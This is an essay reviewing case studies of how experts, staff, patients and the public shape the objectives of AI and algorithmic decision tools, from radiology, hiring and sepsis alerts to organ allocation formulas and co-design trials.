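The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed AI laboratories in the years when developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she wrote that developers often relied on a single expert and on what that expert told them, without watching the expert work. Because they treated knowledge as a set of explicit rules, they left out much of what people know about their jobs, such as whom to ask or when to ignore a procedure.

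Forsythe later worked on a project to build a computer system that would explain migraine to patients. The team included physicians, computer scientists, and ethnographers who studied what patients wanted to know. But as Forsythe reported in *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), the system mostly offered what physicians thought patients should know, such as medical facts about migraine and its drugs. It took the physician's diagnosis for granted and gave little space to patients' concerns about living with the condition. She concluded that a tool meant to empower patients would reinforce physicians' authority over them.

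The facts the physicians supplied may all have been correct, but they misjudged which questions deserved an answer. Consulting more neurologists would probably not have exposed this mistake, because they had the same training. The ethnographers had evidence of what patients wanted, but the physicians and programmers decided what went into the system. Forsythe had taken part in the project she was criticising, so she knew it well but was not a neutral observer.

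### Five radiology tools with high scores

Expert labels can also mislead the people who buy AI tools. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 observing a radiology department at a large US hospital as it considered five such tools. They attended 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed the managers in charge, most of whom still worked as radiologists. All five tools had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the department compared their results with its own experts' labels.

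| Tool's task | Reported accuracy | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, revised by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist's outlines | Went forward |
| Estimate bone age in children | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
| Put urgent chest X-rays first | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus | Went forward |
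| Find cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Uncertain |
| Classify lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Uncertain |

The accuracy figures are not all the same measure, but 1 is the best possible score on each.

The managers had first checked how experienced the labellers were, and after the disappointing results they looked at how the labellers had worked. In the research behind the mammogram tool, radiologists had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that they and the model would have the same information. Radiologists at the hospital considered it malpractice to skip the earlier images. The tool's reported lead of 0.11 over radiologists may therefore have come partly from giving the radiologists a harder task than they face in practice.

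Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Know-what is an expert's explicit answer, such as "malignant", which a label can record. Know-how is the practical skill experts use to reach an acceptable answer when they are uncertain, for instance by checking old scans, ordering another test or asking a colleague. The ultrasound tool received only two cropped images of a lump, while a radiologist would also consider the patient's history. The managers came to doubt the labels themselves, and one admitted having no idea how good the department's own experts were at judging bone age. That doubt fits the low reliability researchers have measured among experts who grade chatbots.

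This explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from simpler ones, such as differences between hospitals in scanners or patients. It also fits the two breast cancer tools less well. Their developers had used biopsies and follow-up, which are better evidence than a radiologist's opinion, while the hospital compared the tools mostly with one radiologist's readings. US radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. If a tool found a cancer that the radiologist had missed, the hospital would have counted it as a false alarm, so a poor score did not prove that the tool was poor. The managers saw this problem and felt unable to judge either tool.

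The managers let the other three tools go forward based on how much harm errors were likely to do. One manager called the current way of measuring brain tumours so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm.

Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that, in fields with well-established knowledge, developers train and test tools on measures closer to experts' know-how. Giving labellers the information they would have in practice is an obvious improvement. But know-how can also contain tacit errors. Radiologists often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and those who are sued can defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practice. Where developers can get biopsy results or a year of follow-up, these are safer targets than a closer imitation of radiologists.

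The managers could reject a tool and choose the labels for their own tests. For the chest tool, they also reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases moved up the queue. But when they discovered that a model's target was poor, they had little power to change it, because regulators approved a frozen version of the model and any improvement, including retraining, needed a new approval.

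### A hiring system meant to remove human bias

Some organisations buy AI because they distrust their own experts' judgement. For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent seven months in the human resources (HR) department of a multinational consumer goods company in Europe. More than 10,000 people a year applied for its 100 graduate trainee posts. The company had bought a system from a vendor that promised to eliminate bias. Applicants played games designed to measure traits such as assertiveness, and the system scored how closely their traits matched those of the company's top performers.

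The top performers were 40 employees with high appraisal scores. If their managers wrote those appraisals, as managers usually do, the supposedly objective target was a record of managers' opinions. The target also had the selective labels problem, because all 40 had already passed the company's hiring process. The group was also small for a system that assessed more than 150 skills and traits. If the developers compared top performers with other staff on each trait at the usual 5% significance level, seven or eight traits would look distinctive by chance alone.

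A pilot found that the company's assessors tended to choose more extraverted applicants, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR managers took this as proof that the assessors were biased. They may have been right, but the same pattern would appear if the managers who appraised staff favoured quieter people.

Once the system was in use, people began to work around it. HR had planned to reject everyone below a fixed score, but less popular programmes did not attract enough applicants, so recruiters varied the threshold by programme and country. A sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire an intern who had done well in his team but had scored 30% on the tests. Other managers feared that the company would keep hiring the same kind of person and began to look for qualities that the system did not measure.

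Human assessors also rejected some applicants whom the system had scored at 92%. An HR manager asked whether the system worked, while the analytics manager suspected that the assessors were wrong. Neither could find out who was right, because the system had been in use for only a few months and they had no record of how its recruits performed. Even a later comparison with appraisal scores would have favoured the system, since it was built to find people like the employees the company already rated highly.

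HR had the most authority over this objective. Its managers collected the data on top performers and used a threshold that the analytics team had calculated. The study describes many arguments about thresholds and exceptions but none about whether to use appraisal scores as the target.

Van den Broek and her co-authors reported in 2021 on a later two-year study, apparently at the same company. The developers had first wanted to keep domain experts "out of the loop", hoping to find patterns in the data that did not depend on the experts' beliefs. But the system also had to be relevant to its users, and the developers went back and forth between excluding HR's knowledge and including it. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, describe the process as cycles of mutual learning, in which both groups reflected on their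 own practices and developed a way of working that combined AI with HR's expertise.

This is good evidence that the developers could not build a usable system without experts, but not that the combined method led to better hires. VU Amsterdam similarly describes a complex matching algorithm that failed because it did not fit the way recruiters worked, while a simpler tool that pointed out overlooked candidates succeeded. However, a tool that suits recruiters can still repeat their mistakes.

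### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In 2016, a group of physicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina proposed the project that became Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system was built. Most of the paper's authors helped to develop it, so they had an interest in its success. One author, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, had independent funding and also published her own accounts.

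The team needed labels for sepsis, which experts define in different ways. It tied its goal to a measure from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes. Since 2015, the agency has required hospitals to report how often they complete a standard sepsis treatment protocol. Duke had performed comparatively poorly on sepsis, and the project's clinical lead had spent several years reviewing cases for the agency. The measure gave the team a workable definition that the hospital already had to follow. This made it a practical choice, but doesn't show that it identifies the patients who would benefit most from treatment. The choice also gave the agency influence over the objective, although it took no part in the team's meetings.

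The clinicians then redefined the problem because they believed that most treatment failures happened when staff did not follow up, not when they failed to notice sepsis. The protocol requires dozens of steps within six hours, so the team designed most of the software to track whether staff had completed them. This belief could have been wrong, and the developers do not report how many failures of each kind occurred. They had firmer evidence for starting in the emergency department, where more than 40% of the hospital's sepsis cases emerged.

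Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reports that the team also chose a goal it considered feasible, which was to manage sepsis better but not necessarily to reduce deaths. This was a sensible choice for a pilot, since most sepsis deaths may be unpreventable. But staff may complete more of the protocol without patients recovering any better.

#### The nurses' part

An earlier alert at Duke had irritated staff so much that they cancelled 86% of its notifications. The team therefore gave Sepsis Watch to a small group of rapid response nurses, who handle emergencies across the hospital. A nurse checks the scores on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. The doctor decides whether to treat, and the nurse may not diagnose the patient. Clinicians reviewed charts several times before choosing the cutoff score for high risk. At that cutoff, nurses would make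 about five calls for each patient who had sepsis.

The calls were awkward because nurses were questioning doctors about the doctors' own patients. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls that doctors sometimes asked why the system had flagged a patient. She had no good answer, because the model does not give reasons. Nurses learned to make the warnings more acceptable by drawing on their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) call this "repair work" and argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue it.

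The nurses' work also makes the model harder to evaluate. Sendak and colleagues found that the nurses learned over time to put the scores in context. If a nurse presses a doctor harder about one warning than another, her judgement becomes part of the system, though the hospital may credit the result to the software in its records. Another hospital that installed the same model without experienced nurses might get worse results.

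Duke's reputation could lead people to overlook this difference. Elish heard that "the Duke brand" strongly affected how much people at smaller hospitals in the network would trust a technology from Duke. One of the project's leads told her that the team would have to revalidate the tool before using it at another hospital.

The nurses had some influence over the system but little formal control. Two of them helped design it, and after the first month their group's feedback led to several changes in the workflow. A committee of leaders from nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, information technology and the innovation team decided on those changes. The clinical team had also set targets for improvement in advance and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. Few of the other projects in these studies had a similar plan for stopping.

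### Targets chosen to fit the data

A series of reasonable steps can also lead business teams away from their original aim. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months with a company's data science team for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). One of the team's projects was for a business that collected details of people who needed car loans and sent those details to dealers. The business wanted to supply better "leads", but its data didn't record how good a lead was. The team considered predicting whether a dealer would finance someone, but found the records of dealers' decisions inadequate and moved towards predicting credit scores instead.

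A credit score is easier to define than a good lead, but it doesn't measure the same thing. A dealer who specialises in customers with poor credit might want the people that a model based on credit scores ranks low. Passi and Barocas found that business staff and data scientists negotiated the problem as they went along and rarely discussed its ethics explicitly. No single person had to approve the whole change from "good lead" to "high credit score", so nobody had a clear duty to object.

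Published articles show signs of the same process. Kernahan and colleagues identified three mismatched clinical tools, and in all three the available data had determined the target. The researchers also looked at how the developers justified continuing.

Two of the teams had hoped to make decisions both better and faster, but their data could not support better decisions, so they aimed only for speed. The articles did not discuss whether clinicians would want faster decisions that were no better. The team behind the back pain tool tested whether adding text from patients' records made predictions more accurate. A team can test this with almost any target, provided it uses the same one before and after adding the text. But the result is useful for choosing treatments only if the gain would carry over to a valid target.

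The developers were also researchers who wanted to publish something new, and they could do so whether or not the tool met its clinical goal. That aim is legitimate, and other researchers benefit from learning about failed attempts, but developers can lose sight of the original problem while they keep working on the tool. Kernahan and colleagues recommend that teams define success before they start and decide what findings would make them stop. Their evidence comes from what developers chose to write, so it may miss disagreements that an observer would have heard.

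### Experts whom developers could not reach

Developers can change a poor target only if someone tells them what is wrong with it, and they often cannot make experts talk to them. Narayanan and colleagues followed AI developers at a large fashion company for four years. The developers needed help from people such as store managers, finance managers and the staff who allocated stock, but none of these people reported to the developers or had to give them time.

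The researchers compared two projects by the same developers, who obtained the expertise they needed in one but not in the other. The developers had more success when it was clear whose responsibility a task was, when the task was central to the experts' jobs, and when different experts did it in much the same way. The developers' general ability can't easily explain the difference, since the same people worked on both projects. But the comparison has only two cases, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

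If the pattern holds elsewhere, developers will get the least help with tasks that experts do in different ways, which is where they need it most. One interview may be enough to describe a task that every expert does the same way. But if 50 store managers each do it differently and only three answer the developer's email, the developer may build those three managers' habits into the objective. A senior manager with authority over both developers and experts could give a wider range of experts time to take part. Some might still hold back because, as Narayanan and colleagues note, experts may fear that a system built from their knowledge will replace them.

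## Participatory design studies: who is consulted and what changes

Most of the experts in these projects were doctors, managers or other professionals chosen by the developers. Participatory projects also bring in patients, families, nurses and charities. Some of these people know things that senior professionals don't, and others have different interests. To judge whether their presence matters, we need to know the objective before and after they were consulted, and few projects publish both.

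Transplant committees have to defend their rules in public. Each formula they use to rank patients is an exact objective that a committee had to choose, though many people would not call such simple formulas AI.

### Years of life and the US kidney rules

Far more Americans need a kidney than donors can supply. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules for who is offered each donated kidney. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how the network spent about ten years replacing its previous rules.

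The old rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. This was easy to understand, but a 75-year-old might receive a kidney that could have worked for 30 years, while a 25-year-old received one that soon failed. In 2007 the network's kidney committee presented a plan based on "life years from transplant":

LYFT = predicted lifetime with a transplant − predicted lifetime without one

A year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a transplant and 15 on dialysis, while a 60-year-old would live 13 with a transplant and 7 on dialysis. The younger patient's predicted gain is 30 − 0.8 × 15 = 18, and the older patient's is 13 − 0.8 × 7 = 7.4. The plan also gave credit for time on dialysis, but predicted gain would have mattered most for the best kidneys.

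Older patients objected. Robinson describes how Clive Grawe, a middle-aged man with an inherited kidney disease, told a public meeting in Dallas that the plan would reduce the chances of people like him. The disease usually destroys the kidneys in middle age, so most people with it could not have joined the list when they were young. Other critics said the formula was too complicated and nobody could predict one person's survival accurately enough.

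The committee tried again in 2011, proposing to give the best fifth of kidneys to the patients with the longest predicted survival and to offer the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that matching by age could violate age discrimination law, and the committee dropped that part.

The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept the priority for the best fifth of kidneys. For most other kidneys, waiting time again counted most, but it now ran from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor had taken years to refer the patient. Patients whose immune systems would reject nearly every donor's kidney received a large boost. The survival score uses only age, years on dialysis (d), diabetes and previous transplants. For patients aged 25 or over who are on dialysis and have had no transplant, it is

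without diabetes: 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(d + 1)

with diabetes: 1.262 + 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(d + 1)

Lower scores are better. After a year of dialysis, a 25-year-old with diabetes scores about the same as a 50-year-old without it. Age still counts, but only in allocating the best kidneys. Patients can calculate their own scores.

The objective had changed from gaining as many years of life as possible to gaining some years while protecting people who had waited. The committee forecast 8,380 extra years of life from each year's transplants, fewer than it had forecast under its earlier plans. Later data cannot show whether this trade-off was right, because that depends on how people value fairness. Patients did not bring about the change alone. Transplant professionals held most of the committee's seats, and the discrimination law gave older patients more power than speaking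 at a meeting would have.

Stewart and colleagues (2016) compared the year before the change with the year after. Transplants in which the donor's and recipient's ages differed by more than 30 years fell by 23%. Transplants rose sharply among patients who had spent at least ten years on dialysis and among those hardest to match, then tapered off as the backlog cleared. Kidneys also travelled further and more of them were slow to start working, but six-month survival of the transplanted kidneys did not change significantly.

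A decade of debate, in which the public argued over how to weigh waiting time, left in place an expert error in the laboratory formulas that determined when waiting time began. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Many laboratories used formulas that raised the estimate for Black patients, one of them by 16%. With that formula, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get a result of about 21 and earn no waiting time. The network banned these formulas for transplant listing in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received an average of about two years' credit.

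### A similar goal for livers in the UK

The UK adopted a goal much like the first American plan's, but its formula favoured older patients. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered giving livers first to the sickest patients (need), to those who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to those who would gain the most life from the transplant (benefit). It chose benefit, and since 2018 the National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score whenever a suitable liver becomes available.

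Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models built from registry data. One predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them over five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ [P(alive at time t with transplant) − P(alive at time t without)] dt

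The five-year limit can change which patient gets the liver. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 14. But if only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older one 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

Researchers found this pattern when they applied the score to 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. Standard measures of liver disease were the same in both age groups.

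| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant, out of about 1,826 | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older people may well die sooner at the same level of liver disease. But the list is a poor source of evidence on this because of the selective labels problem again: patients who receive a transplant stop providing evidence about survival without one. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the limit itself to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, so a gap in the data became a judgement about whose future years count.

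The score also gave implausible results for patients who had both severe liver disease and liver cancer, according to a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia and colleagues. Having cancer could lower a patient's priority, as if it made waiting safer.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, had found signs of a problem in its own monitoring. In the scheme's first years, the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within six months of joining the list fell from 8% to 6%, but the body's report found no such fall among patients with liver cancer or those aged 26 to 39. Older patients gained as livers moved to them from younger people, and death rates became more equal across ages, which is an argument in the scheme's favour.

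The later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

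#### Who designed the score and who changed it

Doctors and statisticians led the design. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* thanks its statisticians and two groups from the Liver Advisory Group, the specialist body that writes the allocation policy. The organisation's medical director for transplantation told the Infected Blood Inquiry that he had served on the design committee and was also a trustee of a liver patients' charity. Patients' interests therefore had some representation through a surgeon who helped to run a charity, but he was not a substitute for a 30-year-old on the waiting list.

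The first changes were technical. Statisticians updated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 the organisation removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. The effect was statistically significant but could be a workflow artefact, because whether a patient is in hospital can depend on local habits as well as illness. The patient organisations also mention an adjustment meant to help liver cancer patients, and in 2025 they were still asking whether it had worked.

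Patients were then consulted about the goal itself in a formal review. The seven organisations wanted the score to count years beyond the fifth and include quality of life, and they wanted its use of age reconsidered. One person in their forties, whose itching had made sleep almost impossible, described a good day as one that included a shower. A score that counts only days alive does not treat ending such symptoms as a benefit.

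The review's draft did more than adjust the old formula. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, it recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, and a right of appeal. The draft also found that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never been made. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and named Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, as one of two people leading its implementation. Advisory groups for each organ now need a patient partner present to make decisions.

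Wider consultation has its own bias, because some patients are better organised than others. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease often diagnosed in young adults, asked for extra points for them. None of the disease-specific charities that signed the joint statement represents people with alcohol-related disease, a common reason for a liver transplant. Extra points for some patients direct livers away from others.

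### Votes on food donations

In both transplant systems, the public commented and a committee decided. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to let participants determine the rule directly. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food to places such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff had been choosing the recipient of each donation.

Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations each compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in things like travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. From these choices, the researchers fitted a model of each person:

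P(prefers A to B) = Φ(w · (x_A − x_B))

Here x is the list of a recipient's features, w is the person's weights, and Φ converts the difference into a probability. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and pick whichever version described them better, and most picked the fitted model.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the recipients. A recipient earns the most points for first place, one fewer for second place, and so on. The system adds up the points and shows staff the highest-scoring recipients. Participants decided how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave nearly half the weight to 412 Food Rescue's staff.

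That choice can decide who gets the food. In this invented case, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A | B | C |
| Recipients | B | C | A |
| Volunteers | A | C | B |
| Donors | B | C | A |

With equal weights, B beats A by 1.25 points to 1.00. If staff have half the total weight and the other groups share the rest equally, A beats B by 1.33 to 1.17. Staff may deserve the extra weight because they see the whole operation, but giving it to them could also reflect status bias. This is worth checking because the experiment on reputation found it to be a poor guide to accuracy.

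Lee and colleagues ran the rule on past donations and compared the results with the staff's decisions. The rule would have sent more food to poorer areas where people had less access to it, with about the same average travel distance. The comparison also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. This is good evidence that the rule did what participants asked, since poverty and distance were among the factors they weighed, but it does not show that more hungry people would have eaten.

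Participants could vote only on the features they were shown. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this objection to the whole approach in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?*, using school assignment as their example. Parents can rank the schools on a list, but they can't use the ranking to ask for more good schools. A food pantry that needs a refrigerator more than another delivery has the same problem.

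### Staff who work with the predictions

Frontline staff often notice a poor target because they have to act on it. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues showed a prototype for choosing antidepressants to fourteen primary care clinicians over two rounds of half-hour sessions.

The prototype displayed a "stability score", the chance that a patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months, and a "dropout score", the chance that the patient would stop treatment early. The clinicians liked the dropout score because they could respond to it with an earlier appointment, a lower starting dose or therapy. They doubted the stability score. One worried that a patient with a high stability score might be suffering side effects at home without reporting them. Staying on a drug is a poor measure of whether it helps,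 and a reassuring score might lead doctors to see such patients less often.

Jacobs and colleagues built the second prototype around the dropout score, so the clinicians had changed which prediction the tool displayed, though nobody retrained a model. The prototype also suggested next steps. Because medical records do not include patients' preferences, it let clinicians enter a patient's symptoms and concerns. The clinicians' input was less useful when a prediction surprised them. The tool gave a high dropout risk to a fictional patient who seemed ordinary to them, and most clinicians who saw advice that conflicted with their expectations abandoned it. No patients took part, although the clinicians kept asking for a tool that patients could use. Someone who had stopped taking an antidepressant might have said which side effects were worth predicting.

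In the intensive care project reported in *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, clinicians helped change what the AI would predict. The team first considered predicting whether a patient would breathe successfully after coming off a ventilator, but this is hard to predict and dangerous to get wrong. The clinicians explained that patients often stay on the ventilator for another day because staff have missed one of two routine tests, which involve pausing sedation and then reducing breathing support. The team switched to the safer and easier task of predicting which patients were eligible for those tests.

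The clinicians also warned the data scientists that nurses' entries for a sedation score in the records did not always match how sedated a patient was. The mismatch caused no harm at the bedside, where doctors looked at the patient, so nobody had corrected it. The team had found no mention of the problem in the medical literature.

Eleven nurses and respiratory therapists then reviewed sketches of the tool. One sketch used past data to predict whether a patient *would* receive the tests. The reviewers said that staff tend to put off uncertain cases, so eligible patients go untested. A model trained on who was tested would learn to predict those omissions. The sketch partly addressed this by listing the most uncertain patients first. The project produced a more sensible target, but it had not yet tested a finished tool, so it doesn't show that the tool shortens ventilation.

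#### The Allegheny child welfare tool

Staff have less influence over a target when they first see it after launch. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, workers answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, a target the county later dropped.

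Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed these workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The workers objected that they had to judge whether a child was in danger now, while the score predicted removal over the next two years. Child welfare officials and courts decide whether to remove a child, so the tool partly predicts their decisions, much as an alert trained on antibiotic orders predicts what doctors will do.

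The target is still informative, however. Researchers, including some who had built the tool, found that children with high scores were also treated in hospital for injuries more often, an outcome that child welfare workers do not produce. Harm that builds slowly also matters, and a worker who considers only immediate danger could miss it. The strongest form of the objection is that a valid prediction of long-term risk can still be the wrong basis for an urgent decision.

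In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that if decisions had been based on the algorithm's score alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county never meant the score to be used alone, and a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better. But the workers were evidently considering something that the algorithm's prediction target left out.

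Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people who had either worked in child welfare or been through it. Many wanted the county to use data to support families or to examine the agency's own conduct, and some preferred no prediction at all. A county that consulted only its staff would have heard the call screeners' objections to the system's target but not these broader objections to its purpose.

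### How often participants can decide

Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined 80 published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Most projects consulted people about their preferences or an existing design. Few gave them power over what the system was for or whether to build it. The intensive care team cites this paper to support its statement that people without a background in AI are rarely involved in discussing a model's objective.

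The people who make decisions about medical tools come from a narrow group. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 scores and rules that doctors use to diagnose patients or predict their outcomes. Of the researchers who developed them, 52% worked in North America and 31% in Europe. Judging by first names, 71% were men.

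Obra and colleagues caution that the link between who develops a tool and whether it is biased is weak, and they did not test whether the tools work worse for anyone. A team made up entirely of American men can still choose a good target, but its makeup is more likely to affect which outcomes seem worth studying and which patients are easy to enrol. For 177 of the tools, researchers had to follow patients after their first visit to determine the outcome, and for 70 of those, they had to contact at least some patients directly. Researchers lose contact more easily with people who lack a steady address or telephone. The developers of one rule for head injuries left out patients they could not reach, so a patient who died at home alone might never have entered the data. A nurse from a clinic for homeless people would probably have pointed this out, and her advice would have been more useful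 than a different mix of authors.

### Participation as cover

If participants can't change the objective, their presence may mainly help the organisation that invited them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues make this criticism in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and call the practice "participation-washing". They point out that AI already depends on huge numbers of participants, such as data labellers, who often get little or no pay and have no say in the result. In a workshop, too, people can give their time and knowledge while the developers keep control and then claim that the community helped to design the product. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participation as work, with consent and payment, and to build relationships that last longer than one project.

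The usual reply is that some influence is better than none, and the evidence here supports this. Clinicians with no formal power got a doubtful score removed from the antidepressant prototype, and kidney patients who could not vote on the committee helped to defeat its first plan. An organisation that waited until it could share power fully would have missed both corrections.

But the reply holds only if people had some influence and consulting them did no harm. The migraine system had ethnographers who knew what patients wanted, but physicians' priorities still prevailed. Such a consultation can leave patients worse off than none, because the organisation can answer later complaints by saying that it has already listened. The timing of a consultation gives some indication of whether it can influence the outcome. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), patients and the public could comment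 on the liver review's draft at a single 90-minute webinar. That webinar would look like a formality if the review team had not also surveyed patients before writing the draft, which recommended several things they had asked for.

People who weren't consulted can also change an objective. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that UK children had been waiting five times longer than adults for a heart. The rules placed them behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. Doctors and families campaigned against this, and on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week. The campaigners could challenge the rule because it was public and they could see whom it put last, whereas families affected by a commercial algorithm often don't know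 what it predicts.

Developers who want to show that they did not consult people just to deflect criticism can publish the objectives they had before and after the consultation, along with the requests they refused and why. The American kidney committee's successive proposals come close to such a record, so outsiders can still argue about whether the committee gave up too many years of life.

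## Trials and deployments of co-designed decision support

A randomised trial with the right comparison can show whether patients did better under a new objective, which a published record of the change cannot show. Supporters of co-design usually claim that clinicians are more likely to use a tool they helped to design, and that the tool will have a better objective. Researchers could test the first claim by giving some hospitals a co-designed tool and others an ordinary tool with the same objective. To test the second, they would have to keep the screens and alerts the same and change only what the system predicts or recommends. None of the trials described here did that, and most compared a tool with no tool.

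### Buprenorphine in the emergency department

Buprenorphine relieves opioid withdrawal and cravings, and people addicted to opioids are less likely to die if they take it, but emergency doctors have been slow to prescribe it. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support System for Emergency Department–Initiated Buprenorphine* (Ray, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of EMBED, a tool to help them start patients on the drug. EMBED has no pop-ups. A doctor who opens it gets a checklist for diagnosing addiction, a scale for judging withdrawal and a script for discussing treatment. It can also fill in the orders, notes and referral.

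Melnick, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *User centered clinical decision support to implement initiation of buprenorphine*, tested EMBED in 21 emergency departments across five US health systems. They randomly assigned 18 clusters of departments to EMBED or usual care. The analysis covered 5,047 patients and 599 senior emergency physicians.

| Measure | EMBED | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started buprenorphine | 12.5% | 12.0% |
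| Patients referred for continuing treatment | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Physicians who started at least one patient on buprenorphine | 44.4% | 34.0% |
| Physicians who prescribed naloxone, an overdose antidote, at least once | 52.1% | 27.4% |

Both physician-level differences were statistically significant, but neither patient-level difference was. EMBED seems to have spread the treatment among more doctors without reaching more patients. Physicians who used buprenorphine at all started an average of 2.3 patients on it in the EMBED group and 3.1 in the usual care group. But the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If the usual rate is 12%, the confidence interval allows for a rate of about 8% to 25% with EMBED.

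Doctors opened EMBED for only 9.4% of the patients, and 62% of those patients received buprenorphine. Melnick and colleagues calculate that opening it for 34% of patients would raise the overall rate to 21%, assuming the additional patients would be as likely to receive the drug as those for whom doctors chose to open the tool. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because only about 7% of the remaining patients in the EMBED group received buprenorphine, compared with 12% of patients under usual care. This would happen if doctors mostly opened the tool for people they already meant to treat.

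The aim was the same in both groups. All the departments received education about buprenorphine and a poster showing how to prescribe it. The emergency physicians who led the research had chosen the question and the outcome measures, and other emergency physicians then helped to make the tool convenient. Patients had no part in the design. The aim was sound, since an earlier trial had found that starting buprenorphine in the emergency department doubled the number of patients who entered addiction treatment. But that evidence came from a trial of the drug, not from co-design. Convenient software also could not make up for a lack of clinics where doctors could refer patients.

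An earlier study at a single emergency department was more encouraging. *Interrupted Time Series of User‐centered Clinical Decision Support Implementation* associated EMBED with a doubling of the rate at which patients started buprenorphine, and described one-on-one training as a necessary part of the intervention. In the trial, each site trained staff in its own way, sometimes by group email. Buprenorphine was also becoming more common everywhere. When planning the trial, the researchers estimated the usual rate at 0 to 2%, but it reached 12% without EMBED. Comparing each hospital only with its own past would therefore have made the tool look very successful.

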